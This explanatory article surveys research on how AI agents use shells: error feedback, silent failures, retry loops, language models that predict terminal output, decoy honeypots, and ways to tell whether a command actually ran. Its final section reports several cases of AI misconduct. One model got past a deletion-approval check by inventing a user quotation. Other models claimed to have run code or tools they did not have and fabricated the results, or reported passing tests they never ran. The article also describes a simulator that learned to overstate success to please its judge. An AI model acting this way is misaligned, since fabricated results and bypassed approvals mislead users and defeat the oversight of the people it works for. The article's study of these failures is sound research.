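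Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher with the pseudo-terminal than with separate commands, while GPT-4o scored lower. Without hints, and counting the best of three attempts, Claude went from solving 17.5% of the 40 exercises to 20%, a difference of one exercise, and GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 10%, a difference of three. When the researchers broke the exercises into guided steps, switching to the pseudo-terminal raised Claude's success rate on the final step from 17.5% to 27.5% and lowered GPT-4o's from 22.5% to 20%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pseudo-terminal lets a model do more but is also more complicated to use. One interface may therefore not suit every model, but both models are long out of date, and these results don't show how current ones would do.

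### Later comparisons of interfaces

In 2024, many researchers expected models to need their own interface. *SWE-agent*, the paper on the repository-repair system of the same name, argued that a small set of commands for viewing, searching and editing files, with brief feedback after each, worked better for a model than the ordinary Linux shell. It tested this with GPT-4 Turbo. The same group later built mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is bash, and reported that much of the special interface was no longer necessary because models had improved. The project page gives a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues. This shows that fresh processes were good enough for this kind of work, but not that they were better than a persistent shell, because the model had also changed.

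Gupta and colleagues ran 38 models through one harness that returned the status, exit code, output and error text of every command. Models in this harness matched or exceeded the published score in 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark. They attribute this to accurate feedback, among other things, but they didn't report scores with each kind of feedback removed. They did test resource limits separately, and found that removing the limits on memory and total time in Terminal-Bench 2 raised the success rate by roughly 5 to 10% across models. Two published scores may therefore differ because one agent had longer to work.

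*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gave the same tasks in business software to an agent with a terminal and an agent with a web browser. The two agents tied in most categories of task, and the terminal agent won where it had to combine several operations to produce the result. The browser agent used between 1.5 and 20.8 times as many tokens as the terminal agent in every category except sorting lists in ServiceNow, a business platform. There, the terminal agent used 249,000 tokens per task, compared with 174,000 for the browser agent, and scored 12.9 points higher. Sorting was also the only category where the better interface depended on the model. Three models scored 12 to 32 points higher with the terminal, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22 points higher with the browser.

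Giving an agent more tools alongside a shell doesn't necessarily make its shell use more reliable. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested agents on two office-work benchmarks and found that bash brought larger gains over predefined tools on TheAgentCompany than on APEX-Agents. When the models had both bash and predefined tools, they used the shell less than in the other setups with a shell, but a larger share of their shell commands failed, and they were less likely to retry a failed command immediately.

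## What does the model gain from seeing real results?

A model often has to guess what is installed on a machine. Suppose a user asks an agent how many orders are listed in `march.csv`, and the model writes a short script, `count.py`, that counts the lines in the file. Some Linux systems provide Python only under the name `python3`, so the first attempt fails:

```
$ python count.py
bash: python: command not found
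[exit code 127]

$ python3 count.py
412
[exit code 0]
```

The model reads the error before it writes the second command, so it can base that command on what happened on this machine. The error shows that the script never started, so the model has no reason to rewrite it and can try another name for the program. A careful programmer could have written one line that tries both names, but nobody can prepare for every way a machine might differ from what they expect.

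If compaction later drops the error message, the model may well start a command with `python` again.

### How repairs add up

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

Now suppose the model sees each failure and its retries repair 80% of them. A step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.99,

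and the whole task with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the number of steps at which the chance of completing a task falls to one half. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, that number is about ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is 14 steps when *p* is 95% and 69 when it is 99%.

The formula without retries assumes that every step is equally reliable, that steps are independent and that the model never corrects itself. The calculation with retries drops the last assumption but keeps the other two. It also assumes that every failure shows in the output and that a failed attempt leaves nothing behind that could interfere with the next one.

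Errors at different steps are probably not independent. A missing package can make five later commands fail for the same reason, and a model's own mistakes can affect what it does next. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. Most models were almost always right on the first word, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. The researchers also rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Recent models that reason before answering did not show this effect. The wrong totals came with no error messages, so the experiment doesn't show that a message like "command not found" does the same harm.

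### Why silent errors escape

The answer of 412 would be wrong if the first line of `march.csv` contains column names, because the file would then list only 411 orders. The script exited with status 0 and printed a plausible number, so the output gives the model no reason to try again. Rerunning the same script would still produce 412.

If half of all failures are silent like this one, retries can repair only the visible half. Each step then succeeds 97% of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8), and the 20-step task succeeds 54% of the time instead of 82%.

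In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice each kind of failure. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system and a travel-booking service, using function calls rather than a shell. In most runs, the test software introduced one fault. Some faults, such as a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter, returned an explicit error. Others altered a correct result without changing its format, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

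The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with an altered value. The second figure probably overstates how often they spotted the alteration, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Some of those reports were justified, since the environments produce their own errors. A line in the prompt asking the agent to check each result made no difference to detection. Kraishan used another model to judge whether an agent had noticed a problem, and its judgements matched a human's in 85.9% of the trials both judged.

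Real services also return misleading results. *SilentProbe* (2026) documents a vendor's API (an interface through which programs request data) that accepts `full_time` as a job type but doesn't recognise `internship`, for which it returns zero rows and a success code. A model that assumes the empty result is accurate will report that no internships exist.

Errors can stay hidden for many steps. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, from seven models in three harnesses. By step 7, half of the runs had made the error that decided the outcome. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the researchers saw no recovery, but it took until about step 16 for half to show any visible sign of the error. Some of the models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. The difficulty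 remains, though, because files and settings last between commands. Bin and colleagues point out that a persistent workspace lets an agent build on earlier progress but can also carry earlier mistakes forward.

### Repairing bugs with and without running code

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that limiting how freely agents could run tests and project scripts made almost no difference to how well they fixed software bugs. The arithmetic suggests that agents should do much worse without feedback, but the study tested only part of this idea. Three agents each attempted 200 bugs, 100 from SWE-bench Lite and 100 from SWE-bench Verified, under five settings, for a total of 3,000 attempts. The table compares the most and least restrictive settings.

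| Agent and bug set | Solved without running code | Solved with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 14% |

The two commercial agents did better by an average of 1.25 percentage points when they could run code, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Across all three agents, 29 attempts succeeded only with execution and 24 only without it. Claude Code used 56 to 62% fewer tokens when it couldn't run code.

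The ban was partly a request in the prompt, and Claude Code sometimes ignored it. When the researchers blocked the test commands outright on the Verified set, Claude Code solved 63% of the bugs, compared with 67% when it had unlimited runs. With 100 bugs in each set, the experiment could easily miss a benefit of a few percentage points.

More importantly, every agent could use `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, so the model still received real results from the machine. The experiment compares running a program with reading its source. An agent under the same ban couldn't run `count.py`, but it could print the first lines of `march.csv` and see the column names. An agent with no observations at all would be much worse off, because it couldn't even read the code it had to repair.

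Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons why running code added so little. The commercial agents usually found the right file just by reading, and many of their tests didn't detect the remaining faults. The agents' own tests had passed at least once for 81% of the bugs that Claude Code failed to fix and for all of those that Codex failed to fix. If a model misunderstands a bug, it may write a test that confirms the misunderstanding. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) also found that exit codes were a poor guide to success. On tasks the agents failed, 21.3% of their test runs returned a nonzero code, only slightly more than on tasks they solved.

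Test output can also hinder the model. OpenCode ran a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with a context window of 65,000 tokens. The model did best when limited to one test run, solving 14% of the Lite bugs and 17% of the Verified ones. With unlimited runs, the output took up too much of the context, and the agent produced a patch for only about half of the bugs.

A test is more informative if the model first works out what should happen. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes an agent that reasons about inputs and expected outputs before it writes tests. This step raised the share of issues the agent resolved from 61% to 68%. A model that had looked at `march.csv` and expected 411 would notice that 412 was wrong.

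Simply requiring an early test seems less useful. When Mehta (2026, *Confident and Wrong*) told GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before editing any code, its success rate went from 44.4% to 44.0%.

### Training on commands that really run

Results can also shape a model during training. In Endless Terminals (January 2026), Gandhi and colleagues built a system that generates practice tasks without human help, in four stages:

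1. A language model writes a task, such as analysing a log, along with hidden details for checking the answer.
2. The model defines a container (an isolated software environment) for the task, and tests confirm that the starting files and programs are in place. If they fail, it has up to three rounds to fix the container.
3. The model writes tests for the finished task, and the system checks that these fail at the start.
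4. OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times, and the system keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds. This stage removes about half of the candidates.

The researchers then trained three small models with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that makes a model more likely to repeat choices that tend to lead to reward. The models ran real commands and read the output after each one. A run earned a reward of 1 if the final tests passed and 0 if they didn't, with no credit for individual commands.

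| Model | Held-out generated tasks, before and after | Terminal-Bench 2.0, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, already trained on recorded terminal sessions | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

The gains were large on new tasks from the same generator and small on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks were written by people. That benchmark has 89 tasks, so Qwen2.5-7B's improvement means it solved about one more task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8% on the benchmark, but with a different harness and a limit of 200 turns instead of 64.

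These results show that a simple reward based on real outcomes can improve a model's terminal work. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from reading the output along the way, because the researchers didn't train a model without that output for comparison. The method is also limited to tasks that o3 can solve, since the system discards the rest. Gandhi and colleagues add that the generated tasks look more like programming-competition problems than the vague requests people actually make.

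### Retrying without learning

Even after this training, the best of the three models often failed to use what it read. It failed all five attempts at 77 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and on 30 of those 77 it got stuck repeating the same sequence of commands. It ran out of turns on 20 tasks, 11 of which also involved loops. Gandhi and colleagues found that, on average, 49% of the commands after the first error were distinct in successful tasks, compared with 18% in failed tasks with loops. Trying something different may help, but a model may also repeat itself because the task is too hard for it to think of an alternative.

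Larger models waste effort too. On *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark based on recordings of people using terminals, the best model solved 62.5% of the tasks, and failed runs used extra computation exploring without progress. Kraishan found that after a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in as many as 22.2% of trials. The calls were rarely identical, so some of them may have been reasonable attempts to fix the arguments.

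A harness can detect the most obvious loops from the commands alone. Mehta flagged any run in which a sequence of three commands occurred at least three times. This check caught all five tasks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro never submitted an answer, and raised no false alarms for Claude or GPT-5.

A model can also act against correct evidence. Mehta correctly fixed a set of bugs, then gave agents the original bug reports. An agent that tried to reproduce the bug would have found the program working. All four models still edited the correct code in 60 to 90% of runs. Mehta counted any submitted edit as a mistake, so these figures include both agents that never checked and agents that misread the result.

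### Loops without an effective bound

A harness can keep a failing run going indefinitely if its loop stops only when the model produces the right kind of output. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) calls this an infinite agentic loop and defines it as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers model calls, tools or other agent operations without an effective condition for stopping.

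Researchers searched 6,549 public repositories of Python agent software with a program that analyses source code without running it. The program maps how model calls, tools, retries and stored messages lead to one another, then looks for cycles that can repeat expensive operations or keep adding to the stored history. It also checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. For example, a cap on an inner agent's turns doesn't help if an outer loop can restart that agent forever.

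The search produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74, and two of the researchers independently reviewed each one. They confirmed 68 infinite agentic loops in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the program had failed to detect, such as a framework's default of three iterations. The researchers also checked the cases flagged by two other AI-based methods and found seven real ones that their own program had not found.

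Retries without a cap were the most common pattern, with 17 cases. In a project called LiteRAG, the code prompts a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, it discards the error and prompts the model again, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens. A sample assistant from NVIDIA has a similar loop. If the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the code adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, so each empty reply makes the next prompt longer.

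The 47 projects make up about 0.7% of the collection, but that figure doesn't measure how often agents run forever. Hou and colleagues identified the loops from source code, and a loop with no limit may still end promptly almost every time. The count also excludes agents that make no progress in ways that can't be seen from the code alone.

Hou and colleagues recommend limits on turns, retries, time and the size of the stored history. These limits cap the waste, but they can't make a repeated action safe. If each pass through a loop sends an email, a limit of 50 passes still allows 50 emails.

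## What happens when no shell exists and the model predicts the output?

In Jonas Degrave's December 2022 experiment, ChatGPT predicted everything its imitation terminal displayed, from file listings to web pages. Many of the predictions were good, and researchers have since built models to make such predictions. Predicted output can be useful, but not for finding out what is on an actual disk.

### What the imitation terminal got right and wrong

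ChatGPT gave sensible output when Degrave entered commands to run short Python programs and start a container. It also printed the first ten prime numbers when he gave it a compact but very slow program for finding them. The program took about 30 seconds on his own machine, while ChatGPT answered in about 10. But ChatGPT never ran the program. The first ten primes appear in many texts, and ChatGPT's response time depends mostly on how much text it writes, regardless of how long the program would take to run.

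ChatGPT also predicted the replies to web requests. Degrave "opened" pages in a text browser and sent messages to ChatGPT's own web address, where an imitation ChatGPT answered. ChatGPT sent no requests to other computers. One reply gave 1.12.1 as the current version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. That version came out in August 2022, although Degrave understood that ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021. ChatGPT didn't look up the version. It may have guessed correctly, or its training data may have included some later text.

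Other people who tried the prompt had mixed results. One of them posted a long session from 4 December 2022 that includes these errors:

| What the user asked for | What ChatGPT printed | What a real shell would print |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a file containing "hi there" | 10 bytes | 9 bytes, including the newline |
| The numbers from 7 to 22 that contain a 1 | 11, 17, 21 | 10 to 19, and 21 |
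| `yes` | An error about a missing operand | The letter `y` on line after line, until someone stops it |

In the same session, the user changed every "h" in a small C program to "g", compiled it and ran it, and ChatGPT correctly printed "go go" instead of "ho ho".

ChatGPT had more trouble with four files named `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`, which held the letters A, X, T and H. It first printed the four letters in the right alphabetical order. When the user asked for the files in a different order, with some repeated, it mixed the file names into the contents and printed lines such as "CT" and "HD". The user then asked for the same list sorted, and ChatGPT sorted the incorrect lines. It then printed the original four letters correctly again. ChatGPT had no files to read, so it could rely only on the conversation, which now included its own mistakes.

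Even the imitation internet connection varied between conversations. One person never got it to work, and another succeeded only after asking for a site's IP address and connecting to that.

### The formal difference

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, write the difference as two formulas. In a real environment,

(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁) ~ *P*( · | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the action, such as a command, and *s*ₜ is the state of the machine just before it. The state includes everything that can affect the result, such as files, running processes, settings and the clock. The environment produces a new state, *s*ₜ₊₁, and an observation, *o*ₜ₊₁. The symbol ~ marks a random draw, because the same command can have more than one outcome.

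A language world model is a language model that someone uses on purpose to predict how an environment would respond. Its formula is

*ô*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*( · | *d*, *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The model receives a description of the environment, *d*, the transcript so far, *h*ₜ, and the action. It returns a predicted observation, marked by the hat on the *o*. The state no longer appears on either side of the formula. The model can't read it and doesn't produce a new one, so only text carries over to the next step. The prediction joins the transcript, and the model treats it as history from then on.

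A deleted file shows why this matters. Suppose `report.txt` contains one sentence:

```
$ cat report.txt
Sales rose in March.
$ rm report.txt
$ cat report.txt
cat: report.txt: No such file or directory
```

The command `rm` deletes a file and normally prints nothing. On a real machine, a later `cat` of that file fails because the system looks for the file and doesn't find it, so no program has to keep a record of the deletion.

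A language world model has to infer that the file is gone, because the transcript contains the sentence about sales and a command that usually deletes a file, but no output from that command. The model then has to apply that inference every time the file comes up, perhaps fifty commands later. If it copies the earlier answer instead, the file reappears. Compaction makes this more likely, because a summary that omits the `rm` command removes the only evidence of the deletion, whereas on a real disk the file would stay deleted.

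The language world model in the example also has no file permissions to check. A real `rm` prints an error if the account lacks permission to delete the file, so when the model prints nothing, its output implies that the deletion succeeded.

*ShIOEnv* (Ragsdale and Boppana, 2025) describes a command's result in four parts: standard output, standard error, the exit code and a "patch", which lists the changes to files and settings. When `rm report.txt` succeeds, it prints nothing and its exit code is zero, so only the patch shows that the file was deleted. Researchers can train a model to predict the patch as well as the printed text, which helps it keep track of changes, but the predicted patch can also be wrong.

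### Which outputs can text alone determine?

Some commands are much easier to predict than others. The difference lies in where the information comes from.

| Source of the output | Examples | What a model can predict |
|---|---|---|
| A program's fixed wording | "command not found"; the empty output of a successful `mkdir report` | The exact text, if it knows the program and whether the command would succeed |
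| Earlier text in the transcript | `pwd` after `cd /tmp`; the size of a file already shown in full | The exact text, if it reasons correctly |
| Facts held only by a machine or a remote server | The time, random bytes, an unread file, a live web page | The right format, with invented details |

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two language world models on more than ten million records of interactions with terminals, phones, web browsers and other environments. In one example, the agent ran `wc -c` to get the size of a file whose contents had appeared on the screen several commands earlier. The model counted the file's characters one by one from the transcript, including newlines, and correctly predicted 53 bytes.

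In another example, a command fetched data from a web server on the same machine and passed it to a program that formats JSON. The server needed Node.js, which was missing. The model reasoned that the server had never started, so the request would fail silently and the formatting program would receive empty input. It correctly predicted the resulting error. The facts required for this prediction were all in the transcript or common knowledge about the programs.

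A few results are too laborious for a model to predict, though a real machine could compute them almost immediately. A program that draws random numbers from a fixed starting value, or seed, prints the same numbers every time. Working them out in text is impractical, so in one case the model tried only to get the format right. Similarly, a model can infer that two identical files have the same cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, without being able to work out its value.

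The model can't deduce facts specific to the machine, but a more detailed description of the starting state can supply them. Degrave's prompt didn't describe the starting state, so ChatGPT had to invent the contents of the disk. A sample prompt from Zuo and colleagues lists the operating system, the versions of the main programs, the free disk space and the working directory. They found that simulated training worked less well without a detailed starting state.

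### How accurate are the predictions?

Zuo and colleagues also built AgentWorldBench, a test based on recordings of agents in real environments. The model receives a real transcript up to some point, along with the agent's next action, and predicts what the environment returned. GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real output and rates its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The average becomes a score out of 100.

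On the terminal part's 354 predictions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 59.2. The larger of the two models from Zuo and colleagues scored 57.7, up from 55.3 before its special training, and GPT-5.4 scored 53.7. Partly correct answers earn points, so a score of 59 doesn't mean that 59% of the outputs were correct. Scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three the researchers compared, although all three ranked the models in nearly the same order.

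The test is lenient about facts that a model can't know. Computed results and the contents of files that the agent has written must match exactly. The version of a preinstalled program only has to be plausible, and the judge checks only the format and range of a process number or timestamp. This is a fair way to compare simulators, but a false prediction can still get full marks.

Web search was the hardest environment in the test, with a best score of 37.8, compared with 68.5 for software engineering. This fits the distinction in the table, since search results depend on pages that aren't in the model's input.

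Separate checks, which used code as well as a judge, suggest where terminal predictions fail. When a command should produce an error, GPT-5.4 predicted one correctly in 88.7% of cases. When the output depended on an earlier change, such as a file written many steps before, the best model in this comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, was correct in 56.1% of cases. The two sets contained different questions, so part of the gap may come from how hard those particular questions were. But there is good reason to expect the second kind to be harder, because a command like `rm report.txt` normally prints nothing, yet it changes what later commands output.

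Long and colleagues tried to fix this weakness by giving the model a written record of the state. Their system, Trace2Env, has two main parts:

- The "worldbook" is a reference on how the environment behaves, compiled from recorded sessions. The terminal version used 20 of them.
- The state record lists what is currently true in this session. For each command, the model proposes an output and any changes to the record, and ordinary code checks the changes before saving them.

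After `rm report.txt`, the record can show the file as deleted, so the model doesn't have to infer the deletion again at every later step. If the record has no entry for a file, the system treats the file as unknown rather than nonexistent.

Trace2Env raised the terminal score from 55.8 to 65.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 60.7 to 64.1 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With DeepSeek, just adding the worldbook to the prompt scored slightly higher, at 65.2. The state record seems to help some models more than others, and it can't guarantee a correct state because the model still proposes what goes into it.

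### Predicting single commands

Exact matches are harder to achieve than good ratings. Ragsdale and Boppana tested several systems on 357 commands from the logs of decoy computers that intruders had broken into. They ran each command in a virtual machine and compared the real output with each system's prediction.

Their best small model, with 220 million parameters, matched the result for 45.7% of the commands. This rose to 48.2% when they trained it only on commands in which most of the arguments made a difference. GPT-4.1-mini matched 24.7% without special training, and Cowrie, a decoy system that uses hand-written rules, matched 16.5%. These matches are slightly looser than "exact" implies, because the researchers replaced numbers with placeholders before comparing the texts, so a wrong file size could count as a match. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, so its result is weak evidence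 of how the best models would do now.

To train models that predict a command's output without running it, the researchers generated 1.6 million commands for 86 programs and executed them in virtual machines, which they reset after every command.

*Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models* (Ragsdale and Boppana, 2026) separates the fixed text in a program's output from the details that vary. If a command prints a file's size as `size=128`, a template supplies `size=` and the final newline, and the model predicts only the gap, `128`. Ragsdale and Boppana extracted the templates from 18.7 million real outputs, and a second model chooses one for each command. If none fits, the main model writes the whole output.

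They measured similarity as

1 − (number of character edits needed) / (length of the longer text).

If the model predicts `size=129`, one of the nine characters (counting the newline) is wrong. The similarity is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89, even though the size is wrong. A model can therefore have a high average similarity and still get the one detail that a user wants wrong.

Templates raised the average similarity across five small models from 0.789 to 0.808. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.488 and Cowrie 0.354 on the same commands, but the five models had the advantage of training on data from the target machine. Filling a template's gaps is harder than copying its fixed wording. Even with the best available template, the similarity of the predicted gaps alone fell from 0.860 when the gaps totalled at most 16 characters to 0.510 when they totalled more than 256.

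### When one wrong prediction leads to another

All of these tests start each prediction from a real transcript or a known machine. In a full simulation, the model must continue from its own earlier answers. Long and colleagues tested this with two text games, ALFWorld, which has household tasks, and SciWorld, which has science experiments. An agent played each game both for real and in a simulation. The researchers then replayed the agent's actions from the simulation in the real game.

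| Game and simulator | Solved in the real game | Solved in the simulation | Solved when replayed for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ordinary prompt | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, ordinary prompt | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

With an ordinary prompt, the agent did better in the simulated ALFWorld than in the real one, but almost none of its simulated solutions worked in the real game. In one run, the agent used a `put` command that the game doesn't support. The simulator's output showed the object in place, and its later output was consistent with that error. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and the agent then found the valid command, `move`.

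These games have a small set of commands, so the figures don't apply directly to a shell. But a shell simulator could make the same kind of mistake, such as accepting an option that a program doesn't have. A simulation can be consistent with its own errors, so consistency alone is poor evidence of accuracy.

### Simulators for training agents

Despite these errors, a simulated environment has some advantages over a real one. Developers don't need to set up a machine for every practice task, and they can include operations that would be irreversible on a live system. They can also create rare faults by describing them in the prompt. One prompt from Zuo and colleagues specifies a computer with 2 GB of free disk space. When the agent installs PyTorch, the download must finish but the installation must fail because the disk is full. Later commands must show the full disk and the leftover file.

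How much an agent improves from simulated training depends on the quality of the simulator. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in 4,000 simulated environments modelled on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle email, files, code and other everyday work. The agent's score on QwenClawBench rose from 47.9 to 55.0 when their larger world model simulated the environments, but barely changed, to 47.8, when the simulator was Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model.

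The simulator's instructions also affect the results of training. On Tool Decathlon, a test that covers 32 software applications, training in an uncontrolled simulation lowered the score from 32.4 to 31.5. When the simulator received instructions about the hidden state and the faults to introduce, the score rose to 36.1.

Agents also pick up habits that suit the simulator. In a search experiment, the simulator invented a fictional world and withheld full answers from its search results. The agent learned to open an average of 4.0 pages per task instead of 2.5. An agent trained with a live search engine opened only 1.5, because the real results often contained the answer. Early in training, the simulator-trained agent scored 50.3 on a test of real web research, while the other scored 45.6. The extra reading helped on that test, but it might waste time on simpler questions.

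While training their simulator, Zuo and colleagues found that it had begun adding remarks about how successfully an operation had gone, because the judge gave such outputs higher scores. Agents trained with such a simulator would learn that their commands work more often than they do. To counter this, the researchers added code-based checks and stricter scoring.

Learning to predict outputs can also help an agent that has a real shell. After the researchers trained a model only to predict environments' responses, its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 33.25% to 39.55%. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the model kept changing the routing rules until it ran out of time. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would reject the address before applying those rules, so it added the address to the list of valid recipients, and the tests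 passed. The prediction was still a guess, but the model could check it by running the command.

### Testing agents and deceiving intruders

Researchers can also use a simulator to test an agent that might do damage. The human overseers in METR's 2023 study did something similar by hand when they blocked an action and made up its result. Long and colleagues were instead thinking of an organisation that has records of how people used an internal system but no working copy to test on. Their simulator can stand in for that system, but its only information about the system comes from the records. The replay results also show that an agent can pass a simulated test with actions that fail on the real system.

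Honeypots are decoy systems that imitate a vulnerable computer so that defenders can watch what an intruder types. Running the intruder's commands is risky, since the intruder might escape from the decoy or use it to attack others. The honeypot Cowrie avoids this risk in its emulation mode by answering from hand-written rules and a fake file system. The rules cover only the commands its developers anticipated, so an unusual command can reveal that the system is a decoy. A language model can produce plausible output for almost any command.

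Invented details are often harmless in a decoy and sometimes desirable. An intruder who opens a file of customer records can't easily tell that the customers are made up, and the defenders prefer fake records to real ones. But the decoy has to stay consistent. Ragsdale and Boppana's template system predicts one command at a time and doesn't track changes between them, so an intruder could delete a file and still read it afterward. They point to MANTIS, another decoy system, which combines a language model with an explicit record of the file system and session history.

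## How can anyone tell whether a command really ran?

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to run a project's tests, and these lines appear in the transcript:

```
$ pytest
14 passed in 0.31s
```

`pytest` runs tests written in Python. A shell may have started it and returned the second line, or a model may have written both lines, because its training material contains plenty of text like this. The characters would be the same in either case. This user believes that the tests ran, unlike someone who asks a chatbot to imitate a terminal and expects invented output.

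An agent's report can also be false when the transcript contains no fake command output. The agent may edit the code, skip the tests and finish with "All tests pass." Or it may run a command, get back an empty or garbled result and make up the missing figure. In the second case, the command and its output are real, and only the closing message is wrong.

### How a harness keeps guesses and results apart

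In a text format like ReAct's, if nothing stops the model after it writes a command, it may write the output itself and then a conclusion based on that output.

A stop sequence prevents this. It is a string, such as "Observation:", that the harness sends along with the prompt. The software that runs the model stops generating text when the string appears. The reply therefore ends just after the command, and the harness can run the command and add the real output before it calls the model again. Models trained for function calling usually don't need the string, because they end a call with a marker that stops generation.

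*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 older models in a ReAct harness that had no stop sequence. If a reply contained a line beginning "Final Answer:", the harness ended the run without executing any action in the same reply. In one set of runs, the commercial models finished 469 times without a tool call. In 462 of those, the model had written an action and a final answer together, so the answer gave the result the model expected. The tools looked up weather, calendars, medical records and products, but the same thing could happen with a shell.

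The interface made a large difference. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling.

Codex's separate item types and call identifiers also let a program check whether a claimed result has a matching `function_call_output` item. If the model writes "14 passed" in an ordinary message, that text stays under the assistant role and has no such item.

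The identifier does not authenticate the result, though. In the stateless requests that Bolin describes, the harness supplies all the earlier results, and nothing in the request proves that a process produced them. For example, the hard-coded reply in Agentless is still a valid tool result.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes audits in which another model investigates the one under test. The investigator can invent tools and write their results, and it can also connect the tested model to real tools on isolated computers. A well-formed result may therefore come from either a real computer or a language model, depending on the session.

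Separate roles are useful only if the software checks them. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model got past the check by supplying a quotation the user had never written. Comparing the quotation with the messages stored under the user role would have shown that it was false.

### How often do models invent results?

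*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the AI research organisation Transluce, reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for running code. When users questioned these claims, the model defended them with more invented details, including a laptop on which it had supposedly run a program.

Newer models still do this, at very different rates. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers prompts that called for tools the models lacked. Claude Opus 4.5 invented something in 64.9% of cases, the later Opus 4.6 in 74.0%, and Mythos Preview in 15.2%. The earlier models often wrote fake tool calls and results, as if a shell or database had returned output. Mythos Preview tended to say that it lacked the tool and offer an alternative.

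The rates are much lower in Anthropic's review of its training runs, which used an automated classifier to find episodes where a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks the models had in common, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed it to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

Opus 4.6 therefore has a rate of 74% by one measure and less than 1% by the other. The two tests count different things, but much of the gap is probably because the first test asked for something the model couldn't do, while in training it would usually have had working tools.

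If the connection to its tools breaks, an agent can write commands that never run without anyone noticing. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent that helps choose settings for metal 3D printing, using tools that query a predictive model. In baseline runs without working tools, 80.4% of answers contained a tool call written as ordinary text, and 17.5% also contained an invented result. One invented result was a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval.

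A filter that looked for fake calls and typical model values blocked 82% of the baseline answers, including every answer with a fake call. With a neutral prompt, the fake calls disappeared, but the agent still gave predictions, verdicts or settings in 90% of its answers to 505 requests for model output, and it never mentioned that no model was available. Only 5% of these answers claimed that the figures came from a model or database. The rest gave unsupported figures without making that claim, which could still mislead a user.

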